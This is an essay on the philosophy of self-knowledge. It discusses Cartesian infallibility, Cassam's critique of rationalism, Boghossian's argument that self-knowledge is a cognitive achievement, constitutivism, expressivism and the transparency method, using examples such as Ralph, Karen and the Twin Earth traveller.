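# Self-knowledge in fallible reasoners: how people, and perhaps AI systems, know or fail to know their own states

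## What self-knowledge is, and what it means to call self-ignorance normal

Philosophers mostly use "self-knowledge" to mean knowledge of one's own sensations, thoughts, beliefs and other mental states, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) does. In everyday use, someone who "knows himself" also knows what he is good at, what he values and why he thinks what he thinks. In *Self-knowledge for humans*, the philosopher Quassim Cassam (2014) complained that his colleagues had neglected this wider kind of self-knowledge. Self-ignorance is the lack of such knowledge. A person can be self-ignorant because she has a false belief on the matter or no belief at all.

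People can know several kinds of things about themselves. A toothache is a sensation. The thought, at noon, that it is nearly time for lunch is an occurrent thought, an event that begins and ends. The belief that April is dry in California is a standing attitude. Attitudes are states such as beliefs, desires, hopes and fears, which have some content (here, that April is dry), and a standing one persists while its owner sleeps or thinks about something else. People can also know their reasons for an attitude, though they sometimes don't. A man may know that he distrusts his new neighbour and have no idea whether the cause is something the neighbour did or merely the neighbour's accent. Finally, people can know their own character. Cassam remarks in a draft of his chapter *The Value of Self-Knowledge* that anyone thinking of joining the army would do well to find out first whether he is a coward.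 He calls knowledge of character "substantial" and contrasts it with "trivial" self-knowledge, such as knowing that one believes one is wearing socks.

Philosophers became interested in self-knowledge because some of it seems unlike any other knowledge. A dentist learns of a patient's toothache from what the patient says, or from a wince. The patient does not seem to learn of it in any way available to the dentist. Philosophers use the term "privileged access" for a way of knowing one's own states that is better than other people's way of knowing them, or different in kind. It is usually called introspection, whatever it turns out to involve.

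### The two Cartesian claims

Two claims about privileged access go by Descartes's name, and both are about as strong as such claims can get.

Infallibility: if a person believes that she is in state S, then she is in S.

Exhaustiveness: if a person is in state S, then she knows that she is in S.

Both claims are meant as necessary truths, so someone who merely happened never to be wrong about herself would not count as infallible. The Stanford entry calls exhaustiveness "omniscience", and other writers say that mental states are "self-intimating". Neither claim entails the other. A woman who could form only true beliefs about her own mind, but formed very few, would be infallible and know almost nothing about herself. A man who knew of every desire he had, but also believed he had a few that he lacked, would satisfy exhaustiveness but not be infallible.

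Descartes probably held neither claim in this form. Paul (2018), in *Descartes's Anti-Transparency and the Need for Radical Doubt*, collects passages that contradict them. In the *Discourse* Descartes wrote that to discover people's real opinions he had to attend to what they did rather than what they said, partly because "many people do not know what they believe". He also thought that people could overestimate the strength of their own beliefs, especially in matters of faith, even while attending to those beliefs. On Paul's reading, Descartes held that people are always conscious of their thoughts, but that knowing with certainty that one has a thought also requires the discipline of doubting everything about bodies. Certainty is a far higher standard than ordinary knowledge, but someone who overrates his own faith has a false belief about it, and so lacks ordinary knowledge too. The Stanford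 entry does credit Descartes with a limited infallibility about sensations, for people who take great care to judge no more than they are aware of. "Cartesian" is best read as a label for the two claims, not as a report of what Descartes taught.

Carruthers (2015), in a review of Cassam's *Self-Knowledge for Humans*, says that few philosophers would still call our attitudes self-intimating and knowable with complete certainty. The Stanford entry gives a counterexample. Kate trusts her therapist, so she believes him when he wrongly tells her that she resents her mother. She therefore has a false belief about her own attitude, and if she is also unaware of what she really feels towards her mother, she is in a state that she does not know about.

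A defender of infallibility can answer that Kate took someone else's word for it, and that people are infallible only when they look for themselves. Gertler (2016), in *Critical notice of Quassim Cassam, Self-Knowledge for Humans*, repeats an example of Cassam's without a therapist. A diner thinks he wants chocolate ice cream, but realises when it arrives that he really wanted vanilla. This example isn't conclusive either, since he may have wanted chocolate when he ordered and then changed his mind.

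A better reason for doubt comes from the nature of standing attitudes. On the usual views, having one partly means tending to act and react in certain ways over long periods, often in situations that have not yet come up. A person can't observe all of that by attending to their current thoughts and feelings. Schwitzgebel, in *Self-Ignorance* (2011), imagines a philosophy professor called Ralph who argues sincerely and well that men and women are equally intelligent. Yet on the first day of term, the women in his class rarely look bright to him. An insightful comment surprises him more when it comes from a woman, and he needs more evidence to be convinced that a female job applicant is clever. Ralph may or may not know this about himself. Schwitzgebel sees no reason to think he is a better authority on it than people who have watched him at work, and Ralph's wish not to be sexist may make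 him a worse one.

None of this rules out weaker claims. Some philosophers limit infallibility to sensations, or replace exhaustiveness with the claim that anyone in a certain kind of state has justification for believing that she is in it, whether or not she forms the belief. Carruthers adds that most philosophers still think people know their own attitudes in an especially direct and reliable way that does not depend on evidence. He and Cassam reject that view too.

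### Homo philosophicus

Cassam's book contrasts real human beings, or Homo sapiens, with Homo philosophicus, an imaginary thinker who by stipulation has exactly the beliefs, desires and other attitudes he rationally ought to have. A draft of the chapter *Psychological Rationalism* gives several examples of the difference between them, which Cassam calls "the Disparity". In one, borrowed from the philosopher Gilbert Harman, Karen comes to believe from an aptitude test that she has a gift for science and music but none for history or philosophy. She then learns that the results were someone else's. Harman predicts that she would almost certainly keep her new beliefs about her aptitudes. In another, from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, people who hear that Steve is shy, helpful and not much interested in the world around him tend to judge him more likely to be a librarian than a farmer, even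 if they know that there are many more farmers.

The name homo philosophicus echoes homo economicus, the unfailingly good chooser of neoclassical economics. Behavioural economists such as Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed that homo economicus does not describe people accurately, and Cassam wants to show the same about philosophy's model. The Disparity matters for self-knowledge in particular because of a theory called rationalism, which holds that people normally learn what their attitudes are by settling which attitudes they have reason to have. Homo philosophicus could rely on that method completely, but Karen might use it, conclude that she no longer thinks herself hopeless at history, and be mistaken.

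Gertler finds the comparison with economics "inapt" because, she says, most people who work on self-knowledge reject the rationalist assumptions, which were never foundational to the field in the way they reportedly were to economics. Carruthers, who likes the book better, similarly notes that philosophers who tie self-knowledge to rational agency need not assume anything as strong as homo philosophicus.

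Gertler's remark seems right as a description of the profession, and it makes Cassam's project somewhat less dramatic. But it doesn't remove his target, because a theory can reject the ideal and still need people to come close to it. Daniel Dennett, one of the philosophers Cassam discusses, calls our rational agency a "myth" yet holds that we are "pretty rational", close enough to the ideal for it to predict what we believe and want. Gertler's remark doesn't settle how close rationalism needs people to be. Schwitzgebel's complaint about the field is different and perhaps deeper. He says the debate has been between "the infallibilists and the not-quite-infallibilists", since even the doubters have mostly looked for odd or pathological exceptions to a success they take for granted. Someone can give up homo philosophicus altogether and still treat self-ignorance as that kind of exception.

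### What "normal" might mean

In the draft chapter on the value of self-knowledge, Cassam supposes that various kinds of self-ignorance are "inevitable and normal for human beings". Anyone who says this could mean at least three different things by "normal".

One is that self-ignorance is always possible, meaning that a person could be in any state, or nearly any, without knowing it. The phrase "almost always on the cards", in the published summary of Cassam's book, expresses this claim. It is little more than a denial of exhaustiveness, and it could be true even if self-ignorance were rare.

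Another is that self-ignorance is common. This is a claim about frequency, and it means little until someone says which states are in question and how to count the failures. Cassam makes this claim too. The BYU Humanities Center quotes a sentence of his on how hard people find it to see into themselves. They "can be, and frequently are", he writes, no easier for themselves to make out than for anyone else, where "can be" belongs to the first reading and "frequently are" to the second. (The same page quotes Nietzsche, for whom we remain strangers to ourselves "of necessity", and that is a stronger claim than either.)

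Schwitzgebel argues for the frequency claim largely by questioning which cases are typical. Optimists like to start from a person looking at a large red object in good light, or someone who has just had a 60-pound barbell land on their toe. He agrees that people hardly ever go wrong in such cases, but asks why anyone should take them as typical. For attitudes, he allows that people know well enough which ice cream they prefer, but thinks they do much worse with their central values and their background assumptions about other people. His examples are Ralph, religious believers who do before God what they would not do before a neighbour, and his own habit of saying that family comes before work while leaving early and coming home late. These cases are recognisable, but nobody has counted them. The count would also depend on what a belief is, so two people could agree on every fact about Ralph's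 behaviour and still disagree on whether he is self-ignorant. If Ralph believes whatever he sincerely affirms on reflection, then he knows what he believes and merely fails to live up to it. Schwitzgebel rejects this reply as too "linguistic and intellectualist". He holds that beliefs show in what people do and feel as well as in what they say, and that Ralph is in a mixed state that is neither quite belief in equality nor quite the lack of it.

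On the third reading, ignorance is the default and self-knowledge needs explaining. Cassam uses "norm" this way in a draft of his chapter *Predictably Irrational?*, though he is discussing rationality there. He says philosophers think irrationality calls for an explanation because they treat rationality as the norm. Some philosophers hold that in a rational agent, having an attitude and knowing that one has it go together by their very nature. If so, when a woman doesn't know what she wants, we need to explain what got in the way, such as shame or self-deception. But if having a desire does not by itself bring knowledge of it, we need to explain how she ever finds out what she wants. Cassam's description of self-knowledge as a "genuine cognitive achievement" suggests the second view.

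Evidence for one of these readings is usually not evidence for the others. The case of Kate and her therapist makes it plausible that people can be wrong about their own resentment, but it doesn't show how many are. Frequency doesn't settle what the default is, either. In a bad winter half a town may have influenza, but the doctor still treats health as the ordinary condition and looks for the cause of the illness. Conversely, nearly every adult in Finland can read, but nobody is born able to, so the ability to read needs explaining. Self-ignorance could likewise be everybody's starting point and still be rare among adults. The readings are connected in one small way, since if people are in fact ignorant of some state, then ignorance of that state is possible. But even widespread ignorance about character would leave open whether anyone could overlook a severe pain.

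### Fallible, ignorant, irrational

Cassam took his chapter title from a bestseller by the behavioural economist Dan Ariely, who describes an advertisement for *The Economist* with three offers: the internet edition for $59, the print edition for $125, or both for $125. Among management students at MIT, 84% chose the combined offer, 16% chose the internet edition, and nobody chose print alone. Without the print-only offer, 32% chose the combination and 68% chose the internet edition. The print-only offer had made the combination look like a bargain, even though nobody chose it. Ariely's main lesson is that people are pawns of forces they largely fail to comprehend, which he treats as an example of human irrationality.

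Cassam objects that not knowing what influenced you is not a kind of irrationality. He follows the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who holds that people are irrational in the strict sense when their attitudes fail to conform to their own judgements about what they have reason to think, feel or do. A student who misses the effect of the decoy has not gone against any reason she recognises, and nothing suggests that she ought to have noticed the effect. The figures Cassam reports show what the students chose but not how they would have explained their choices, so their ignorance is an assumption, though a likely one.

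Under that definition, fallibility, ignorance and irrationality can each occur without the others. Someone is fallible about a state if they can have a false belief about it. The diner who once mistook his craving is fallible about his desire for ice cream, but tonight he wants vanilla, knows that he does, and orders it, so he is neither ignorant nor irrational. Paul quotes a letter in which Descartes says that an infant feels pain when wind distends its intestines but does not reflect on it. If the infant cannot yet form beliefs about its own states, it is ignorant of its pain without being fallible about it. It is not irrational either, because its pain does not go against any judgement of its own.

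A person can be irrational without either of the others. Cassam's example is a man who is afraid of the spider in his bathtub, and who knows both that he is afraid and that he has no reason to be. Even if he were infallible about all his fears, this one would be just as irrational.

Derek Parfit defines irrationality more broadly. He also calls people irrational when they fail to respond to clear and decisive reasons, whether or not they see them as reasons. Some self-ignorance might be irrational by this definition. If Ralph's colleagues showed him ten years of his own hiring notes and he still thought himself impartial, Parfit could call him irrational, but Scanlon could not, as long as Ralph saw no reason in them to doubt himself. Gertler thinks Cassam's quarrel with Ariely over the word "irrational" is "largely verbal", and she may be right about the word. But the infant and the student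 with her magazine subscription are ignorant without being irrational on either definition, since neither has ignored a clear reason.

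## What makes self-knowledge a cognitive achievement

A cognitive achievement is, roughly, knowledge that rests on observation, inference or some other exercise of ability, and that a person could have failed to gain. Cassam thinks self-knowledge is an achievement of this kind. In *Content and Self-Knowledge*, Paul Boghossian (1989) had already asked whether it could be, and argued that people could know what they think in only three ways: by inference, as they infer other people's thoughts from what those people say and do; by observation, through some kind of inward looking; or on the basis of nothing, or at least nothing empirical.

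Boghossian sees serious problems with all three. He rejects inference as the general answer because people often know a thought the moment they have it, before it has affected their behaviour, and because a person who infers what she believes from her other beliefs must already know those. He calls the result a paradox rather than concluding that people don't know their own thoughts, and says he is confident that one of the three options will work, though he can't yet say which.

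### Knowledge that rests on nothing

Some knowledge seems to need no evidence. A walker lost in fog who thinks "I am here now" is right, even if she has no idea where she is. Her thought is contingent, since she might have stayed at home, but the concepts "I", "here" and "now" guarantee that it is true whenever anyone thinks it. She can therefore know it just by thinking it. Boghossian calls such knowledge "cognitively insubstantial".

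The philosopher Tyler Burge had suggested that some self-knowledge works in a similar way. Suppose a woman judges, "I am thinking that writing requires concentration." She has to think that writing requires concentration in order to make this judgement, so making it is enough to make it true. Boghossian accepts this but says that it covers very little self-knowledge. The woman could judge that she *believes* writing requires concentration without believing it, or that she *fears* it without fearing it. Even "I just now thought that writing requires concentration" does not make itself true, because she may be wrong about what went through her head a moment earlier. Yet Boghossian considers knowing what one has just thought a central case of self-knowledge.

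### The argument from error

His main argument that self-knowledge is not insubstantial has two premises.

1. Self-knowledge is incomplete and fallible. People are in some mental states without knowing it, and have false beliefs about others.
2. The best explanation is that people are sometimes well placed to get the relevant evidence about their own states and sometimes badly placed.

It follows that self-knowledge depends on evidence, and so is a cognitive achievement. Boghossian also points out that people can choose how much attention to pay to their thoughts, and that most adults report their inner states better than children do. Neither fact would make much sense if self-knowledge were not an achievement. He thinks fallible self-knowledge is harder to explain than perfect self-knowledge, though philosophers since Descartes have assumed the opposite. If people were never wrong about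 themselves, it would be tempting to say that they needed no evidence.

Few philosophers would now dispute the first premise, but it is much more plausible for some states than for others. Boghossian allows that both Cartesian claims may be true of sensations, since he cannot conceive of a pain that the person in pain fails to notice. He adds in a note that if being in pain includes knowing that one is, then knowing it can't be an achievement. So his argument applies to the diner who orders chocolate ice cream and finds that he wanted vanilla, but perhaps not to a patient with toothache.

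The second premise is weaker. Lecture slides for MIT's *Topics in Philosophy of Mind* (2005) raise the case of seeing a tomato. On one view of perception, a shopper who sees a tomato does not infer that it is there from anything else she knows, such as how things look to her. Her knowledge is in that sense not based on evidence, but she can still mistake a wax tomato for a real one. A belief can therefore lack evidence in this sense and still be open to error.

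In *Authority and Estrangement*, Moran (2001) gives two examples of judgements that don't involve the senses in the ordinary way. A person asked the time may shut her eyes, think, and answer that it must be nearly noon, without looking at a clock or the sun. She may also know that her knee is bent without observing it. Such judgements depend on attention, some people are better at them than others, and anybody can get them wrong. Boghossian took these features as signs of an achievement, and Moran finds them in judgements made without observation.

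Moran concludes that Boghossian has conflated two meanings of "cognitive achievement". In the broader sense, a judgement is an achievement if its truth does not depend on anyone's making it, as with "my knee is bent" but not "I am here now". Boghossian's official definition is narrower and requires observation or an inference from observation. People's mistakes about themselves support only the claim that self-knowledge is an achievement in the broader sense. Even a sense of time may use evidence, such as hunger or a memory of breakfast, without the person noticing. But if evidence need not be anything she could cite or has looked at, we no longer learn much from the argument about how self-knowledge works.

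### Inner sense and the traveller to Twin Earth

If self-knowledge comes from observation, something in the mind must do the observing. According to *Précis*, Coliva's (2018) summary of her own book, David Armstrong and William Lycan defended a version of this view in which a reliable mechanism scans a person's mental states and produces beliefs about them. Philosophers call this an inner-sense theory. It explains error easily, since the mechanism can miss mental states or misread them.

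Boghossian objects that a scanner directed at a thinker's inner states could not pick up everything that determines what a thought is about. Many philosophers hold that the content of a thought depends partly on the thinker's surroundings. A man on Earth thinks about water, which is H2O. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where the lakes are filled with a different liquid, XYZ, that seems exactly like water. The man's duplicate there thinks about XYZ, which philosophers call "twater". The two men are alike inside, so inspecting their inner states could not reveal which liquid either is thinking about. Boghossian compares their thoughts to coins that look identical and differ in value only because they come from different mints, so that nobody could tell what a coin was worth by examining it.

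Ordinarily this might not matter. A shopkeeper can know by looking that he has a dime in his hand, even if he couldn't tell it from every possible forgery. But if his town is full of forged dimes, he has to rule out a forgery before he can know. Boghossian therefore imagines a traveller who unknowingly moves back and forth between Earth and Twin Earth, staying on each long enough for his concepts to change to fit it. For him, the possibility that he is thinking about the other planet's liquid is as real as the forgeries are for the shopkeeper, and he can't rule it out by looking inward. So he seems not to know what he is thinking, even while he is thinking it.

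The problem would remain even if a thought's content did not depend on the thinker's surroundings. On the main alternative view, a thought is about water rather than gin because of what tends to cause it and what it tends to lead to, and the thinker could not learn this just by inspecting the thought.

Burge's reply relies on judgements that contain their own subject matter. When the traveller thinks "I am thinking that water is a liquid", the thought he ascribes to himself is part of the thought that ascribes it. If a move to Twin Earth changes one, it changes the other too. He is therefore right in both places, though he could not say what distinguishes them. *Self-Knowledge Failures and First Person Authority* makes a similar point about the theory that surroundings fix content. The theory would threaten people's authority about their thoughts only if it threatened their ability to think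 those thoughts while ascribing them to themselves, and it is hard to see how it could.

Boghossian answers with an argument about memory. If the traveller later learns of the moves, he will not be able to say whether yesterday's thought was about water or twater. If he knew yesterday and has forgotten nothing, he should know today. He doesn't, so Boghossian concludes that he never knew. An objection in MIT's slides is that the traveller may have lost some information, whether or not we call this forgetting. In the version of the story Boghossian tells, this loss is easy to explain because each move replaces the traveller's old concepts with new ones. Once back on Earth, he can't even think the thought he had on Twin Earth, though his memory may be as good as anybody's. Boghossian says the story could also be told with the traveller keeping both sets of concepts. This explanation would fail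 in that version.

The inner-sense theorist could also borrow from Burge. Suppose the mechanism copies a belief's content into a new belief that begins "I believe that", without examining the first belief to find out what it is about. The new belief would include the same content, whatever determined that content, and the mechanism could still go wrong by failing to run or by recording a hope as a belief. The coin comparison would then be a poor guide, and it is doubtful for other reasons too. Boghossian needs the principle that nobody can detect a relational property just by inspecting a thing, and the University of Notre Dame's *Boghossian's argument that self-knowledge can be justified by neither inference nor introspection* (2004) lists weight and, on some theories, colour as possible exceptions.

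An account of introspection may not need a scanner. Macdonald (2014), in *In My 'Mind's Eye'*, describes someone driving home who suddenly realises that she has stopped concentrating on the road and is going over a job interview from earlier that day. The thoughts came first and then caught her attention. Macdonald takes the thoughts and the realisation to be distinct states, the first causing the second, and allows that someone could misidentify such a thought without being irrational. The realisation looks like an achievement, even though the driver didn't go looking for anything.

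Moran wants to treat self-knowledge as an achievement without explaining it as inner perception at all. He thinks the coin comparison gets wrong how people are related to their thoughts. A man thinking of his mother has no unlabelled picture to interpret, so he doesn't check the woman's hairstyle to make sure she isn't his mother's twin. Moran also thinks that treating a person as an expert witness to her own mind ignores her ability to make up her mind. He imagines a lender asking a borrower whether he intends to repay the money and hearing, "As far as I can tell, yes." The lender would be right to worry, even if the borrower had excellent evidence about himself.

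Coliva complains that Moran never explains why this sort of self-knowledge should count as an achievement. The complaint has some force. The examples of the clock and the knee show that a person can have substantial knowledge without observation, but Moran says they may not be models for knowledge of attitudes. He doesn't think people just happen to be good at knowing what they intend, the way they happen to be good at guessing the time.

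### When the attitude and the belief about it are not separate

Constitutivists explain that connection by holding that, for some states, being in the state and believing that one is in it are not wholly separate facts. Inner-sense theorists make the natural-seeming assumption that wanting something is one fact and believing that one wants it is another. Parrott (2017), in *Self-Blindness and Self-Knowledge*, quotes Sydney Shoemaker's version of constitutivism, on which the belief that one believes something has the first-order belief "as an essential part". Nobody could then believe that she believes something without actually believing it. Shoemaker argued for this partly from what it takes to be rational.

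On Coliva's formulation of the general claim, under the right conditions a person has an attitude if and only if she judges that she has it. Constitutivists disagree about which half of this biconditional matters most. Shoemaker starts with the attitude and says that a rational person who has it, and has the relevant concepts, will also believe that she has it. Crispin Wright starts with the judgement and holds that what a person says she intends normally settles what she intends, because deferring to her is part of treating her as a rational subject. Parrott doubts that Wright is a constitutivist, since an account of how we treat such statements need not deny that the intention and the judgement about it are separate states.

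Moran objects that Wright's biconditional could be true even if self-knowledge were a cognitive achievement. Similarly, on a familiar analysis, something is red if and only if normal observers in good light would judge it red, but people still find out that a tomato is red by looking at it.

The best case for constitutivism comes from errors that we can't make sense of. In The Brains Blog's *First-Personal Self-Knowledge*, Coliva imagines someone who bangs her elbow hard against a wall, winces, moans and says "I am not in pain". If she understands the word "pain", we would think she had gone briefly mad, not that her inner scanner had misfired. Any procedure for finding things out could go wrong in a sane person who understands the question, so Coliva concludes that no such procedure is involved. She also argues from intentions. A mother who notices that her son is behaving oddly thinks it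 over and concludes, "I intend to take him to lunch, just the two of us." She forms the intention in reaching that conclusion, so there was no earlier intention for her to detect.

Constitutivists then have to explain the errors that do occur. Coliva divides beliefs, desires and intentions into commitments, which people take on by judging what is true or worth doing, and dispositions, which may be unconscious. Suppose a woman has good evidence that her husband is faithful, and judges that he is, but goes through his pockets and flinches when his phone rings. Coliva says that she has a commitment to his being faithful and a disposition to the contrary, and that she is right about the commitment. This describes the case without saying that she is wrong about what she believes. Slips of the tongue and muddled states of mind fall outside the conditions under which constitutivists say people are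 right about their own states. *How to commit to commissive self-knowledge* (2024) offers a further reason to think that commitments and beliefs about them are not separate. It says that both consist in the same dispositions to draw inferences.

The distinction between commitments and dispositions is useful, but if the woman doesn't know that she is disposed to distrust her husband, she is still ignorant of something important about her mind. Coliva accepts this, and holds that people usually learn of their dispositions by inference, much as an observer would, and that this knowledge is an achievement. So she disagrees with Boghossian only about some states, chiefly sensations, simple emotions like fear, perceptions and commitments. The appeal to the right conditions is less convincing. If those are just the conditions in which people don't make mistakes, the biconditional is trivially true,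 and Moran warns that Wright's version risks this.

Parrott thinks that ignorance and error count in favour of treating a state and the belief that one is in it as distinct. He argues that when being one thing is part of being another, we can't imagine the second without the first. Nobody can imagine a scarlet object that isn't red, for example. But it is easy to imagine a man who thinks he believes in God and doesn't. Parrott grants that this isn't decisive, since people can imagine impossible things. Constitutivists still have to explain why we can imagine such a man if he is impossible, and they have the best chance of doing so for commitments, which people form by judging.

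### Avowals

Expressivists start from avowals, statements such as "I'm bored" or "I'm hoping for rain" in which a person speaks of her present state of mind without appealing to evidence. Dorit Bar-On holds that an avowal directly expresses the state it mentions, somewhat as a yawn expresses tiredness, but that an avowal can also be true or false. According to *Speaking My Mind*, the University of Connecticut's summary of her book, she separates what avowals mean from how people come to make them, and claims that expressivism is compatible with genuine self-knowledge.

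This would explain why it is odd to ask someone how she knows that she is bored. It also explains error differently than Boghossian does. A child in a doctor's surgery might cry "It hurts!" just before the needle touches her arm. Her cry is sincere but false. Fear made her express a pain she didn't have, and it would be strange to say that she had weighed the evidence badly.

Ignorance is harder for an expressivist to explain. Ralph, the professor who argues that men and women are equally intelligent but doesn't treat his students as if they were, can't avow his prejudice. If his colleagues convince him of it, he will say "I suppose I do look down on them", but he will be reporting what he has learned. Coliva, who is sympathetic to Bar-On, thinks expressivism works best for sensations. She adds that it doesn't fit the mother planning lunch, whose statement forms her intention and so can't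 express one she already had.

Even where the account fits, expressing a state is not obviously the same as knowing that one is in it. A review of *Speaking My Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews remarks that showing avowals to be safe from one kind of error doesn't explain why we take them to be true, or why they amount to knowledge. Bar-On has her own account of both, which she defends in a debate with Wright in *Expression and Self-Knowledge* (Bar-On and Wright 2023). Some of the disagreement depends on where one starts. In *Knowledge of Our Own Minds and Meanings*, Wright (2012) says that philosophers who begin with the practice of avowing will look for explanations like Bar-On's, while those who begin with the thinker will find them irrelevant. A monk under a vow of silence knows that his back aches. Bar-On can say that he avows it in thought, but it is less clear that a thought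 addressed to nobody expresses anything.

### How much of an achievement

Calling self-knowledge an achievement may mean only that it has an epistemic basis, in the sense that something makes the belief better than a lucky guess and the person could have got it wrong. It may instead mean that self-knowledge takes effort or skill, or that the person had to overcome an obstacle, such as shame. Seeing a bus go past has an epistemic basis but takes no effort. Reading an X-ray takes skill, and a doctor who reads her own may also have to overcome a wish not to know. Overcoming an obstacle doesn't always take skill, however. Coliva notes that a person may need someone else's help to see that what she feels is love or envy, and a friend's blunt remark can end a person's years of denial without any skill on that person's part.

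The argument from error supports at most the claim that self-knowledge has an epistemic basis. If "achievement" means only that, self-knowledge could be an achievement and still be easy, and self-ignorance could be possible but rare.

Knowing "I am thinking now" is not an achievement in any of these ways. Like "I am here now", it is true whenever someone thinks it, and she needs neither evidence nor practice to know it. Knowing anything more specific about her thinking is an achievement. The driver who realises that she has been thinking about her interview could have got home without noticing, or could have mistaken what was on her mind. In *Understanding Baseless Self-Knowledge*, Roessler reports that Matthew Boyle draws a similar contrast, treating a basic awareness of oneself as part of having a human mind and the capacity to reflect on it as a further accomplishment.

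"I want a martini" is a harder case. If the drinker has a standing taste for martinis, or a craving that began before the barman asked, he can be wrong about it, and his belief needs some basis, perhaps a pang or pleasure at the thought of the drink. If he has no preference until he looks at the menu and settles on a martini, Coliva would say that he makes it true that he wants one by deciding, so knowing it is no achievement. In either case, knowing what he wants rarely takes effort. Obstacles are possible but unusual. For example, a man three weeks into giving up drink may hide the desire from himself by thinking that he has only come to the bar for the company.

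Sincerely judging "I am a coward" can't make it true, and no constitutivist claims that it can. To know it, a person needs evidence from what they have done, felt or avoided. A man who believes it only because his father always said so may have a true belief without having knowledge. It also takes some skill to tell cowardice from prudence, especially in one's own case. Cassam's prospective soldier faces considerable obstacles as well. If he has never been in serious danger, he has little to go on, and if he has been in danger and run, he has a strong motive to remember it as something else.

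## Learning one's attitudes by asking what there is reason to believe or want

When asked "Do you think there is going to be a third world war?", most people will think about armies and alliances, not about themselves. The philosopher Gareth Evans wrote in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982) that when people say what they believe, their eyes are "directed outward", and that they consider exactly what they would consider if asked "Will there be a third world war?" Andreotta and Winokur's *Thinking Through Transparency* introduces a volume of essays on this idea, nearly all of which mention Evans's passage.

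Philosophers say that the question about the belief is "transparent" to the question about the war. The transparency method is to answer a question about one's own mind by answering a question about the world. Some writers also call the mind "transparent" to mean that people always know their own mental states. This is the exhaustiveness claim, which most defenders of the transparency method reject.

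Evans said that people *must* look outward to answer his question. Conlan, Merlo and Wright (2020), in *Eyes Directed Outward*, reply that someone could truthfully say "I've never thought about it" without considering the world at all. They add that in ordinary conversation the person asking only wants to know about the war, so nobody hears the question as one about psychology. A more defensible claim is that people *can* find out what they believe by looking outward, even when the question is about their minds.

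It is still puzzling why this should work, because whether a war is coming is a separate question from whether a woman believes it is, and the answers can differ in either direction. Moran raised the problem himself in 2003, in a passage quoted in *Matthew Boyle, Transparency and reflection* (2025), a review of a book by the philosopher Matthew Boyle. Moran asked what right a person has to think that her reflection on the reasons for a claim has anything to do with whether she believes it.

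Moran answers that a person's reflection settles what she believes. If she weighs the reasons and concludes that there will be a war, she thereby comes to believe it, so she doesn't need to check afterwards whether she does. He thinks this is why knowing one's own mind involves agency.

Moran's version can also cover attitudes other than belief, since there can be reasons to want, hope for or fear something. According to Michael Roche's review of *Self-Knowledge for Humans*, Cassam therefore states the method in terms of rationality, following a suggestion by David Finkelstein. A person who wonders whether she has some attitude does three things:

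1. She asks whether she rationally ought to have the attitude.
2. She answers by considering the reasons for and against.
3. If the answer is yes, she concludes that she has it. If the answer is no, she concludes that she doesn't.

Cassam's main objection is that the last step is reliable only if people mostly have the attitudes they ought to have. The Disparity between real people and homo philosophicus suggests that they often don't. Gertler mentions two of the tendencies that Cassam cites as evidence. People tend to keep beliefs after the evidence for them is gone, and to give more weight to evidence that confirms a belief than to evidence against it. Cassam doesn't think these tendencies make people irrational, because it is sensible to take shortcuts when time and attention are limited. But a sensible shortcut can still leave someone with a belief that her reasons don't support.

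### Three attitudes put through the method

Psychologists call it "belief perseverance" when a belief survives the loss of its evidence. In a 1975 experiment, Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard showed people 25 pairs of suicide notes and asked them to pick the genuine note in each pair. Whatever the participants answered, the experimenter told some that they had got 24 right, some 17 and others 10. The experimenter then explained that these scores were invented. Participants who had been told 24 still rated their own ability at the task higher than those who had been told 10 rated theirs.

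The effect has been replicated, but people can give up such beliefs, though they often need to be told more than that their evidence was false. In a second experiment, Ross and his colleagues also explained belief perseverance to some participants, which largely removed the effect. Cathy McFarland, Adeline Cheam and Roger Buehler found the same effect in 2007 with a different test, and it disappeared when they told people that both the test and the score were bogus.

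Karen resembles the participants who heard that they had done badly. She still thinks she is hopeless at history after learning that the aptitude test results were someone else's. Suppose she tries to find out whether she still believes this by asking whether she ought to. Her only evidence was the test, so she answers no and concludes that she no longer believes it. But she still avoids history courses and expects to fail any she has to take, so her conclusion is false.

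One way she could avoid this mistake is to ask Evans's question, "Am I hopeless at history?", instead of Cassam's, "Ought I to think I'm hopeless at history?" It would probably still seem to her that she is, and she would correctly conclude that she thinks so. The people in the 1975 experiment were likewise answering a question about their ability, not their beliefs, and their answers still reflected the discredited scores. The experiment is therefore good evidence that beliefs outlast their grounds, but it doesn't show that people misreport those beliefs.

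Alternatively, thinking about the test might finally change Karen's mind. Her conclusion that she doesn't think she is hopeless would then be true, but she wouldn't learn from it what she had believed that morning. Gertler (2011), in *Self-knowledge and the transparency of belief*, objects to the method in general because considering whether something is true may give a person a new belief when she wanted to know about an old one.

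A person can learn of even an eccentric belief by asking what she ought to believe. Conlan, Merlo and Wright mention a mother who is convinced of her son's innocence even though someone caught him stealing. The method requires her to answer by her own judgment, and she may think that the witnesses are lying and that her son has always been honest. She will then say that she ought to believe him innocent, and conclude, correctly, that she does. If the method instead required her to answer as an ideally rational judge would, she would say that she ought to believe him guilty, and wrongly conclude that she does.

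The method's success therefore depends on how closely people's attitudes match those they *judge* they ought to have, not those they actually ought to have. The mother is nothing like homo philosophicus, but her belief fits her own view of the evidence. Someone could be wildly unreasonable and still use the method successfully, as long as she was equally unreasonable in assessing her reasons. Much of the evidence for the Disparity shows only that people reason badly, which isn't enough to refute Moran.

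The man with the spider in his bathtub is a better counterexample, because his fear is unreasonable by his own standards. He asks whether he ought to be afraid and answers no, because he knows the spider is harmless. By this method, he would conclude that he isn't afraid, but he is afraid enough to have left the bathroom. The drinker who has recently given up alcohol has the same problem with a desire. He thinks he has no reason to have a martini and a great deal of reason not to, but he badly wants one.

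### Alienation

Moran and Boyle can accept these cases. On their view, the method reveals attitudes that respond to a person's reasons, and a person is alienated from any attitude that doesn't. He may still know that he has it, but roughly as someone else would. The review of Boyle's book gives the example of a patient in psychoanalysis who has absorbed his analyst's outlook so well that he can tell at once which beliefs the analyst would attribute to him. He attributes these beliefs to himself without consciously holding them. He might say "I believe my brother cheated me" but answer "Of course not" if asked whether his brother had cheated him.

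Boyle uses alienation as an objection to his opponents too. Roessler describes an expert on international affairs who says she believes there will be a third world war. When asked how she knows she believes this, she replies that she has judged that there will be one, and that people's judgements are good evidence of their beliefs. Boyle responds that he would want to speak to "the believer herself", not to her biographer. She has good evidence, but she speaks as if her opinion about the war were one more fact to report. Boyle thinks any theory on which people normally *find out* what they believe makes everyone like this expert.

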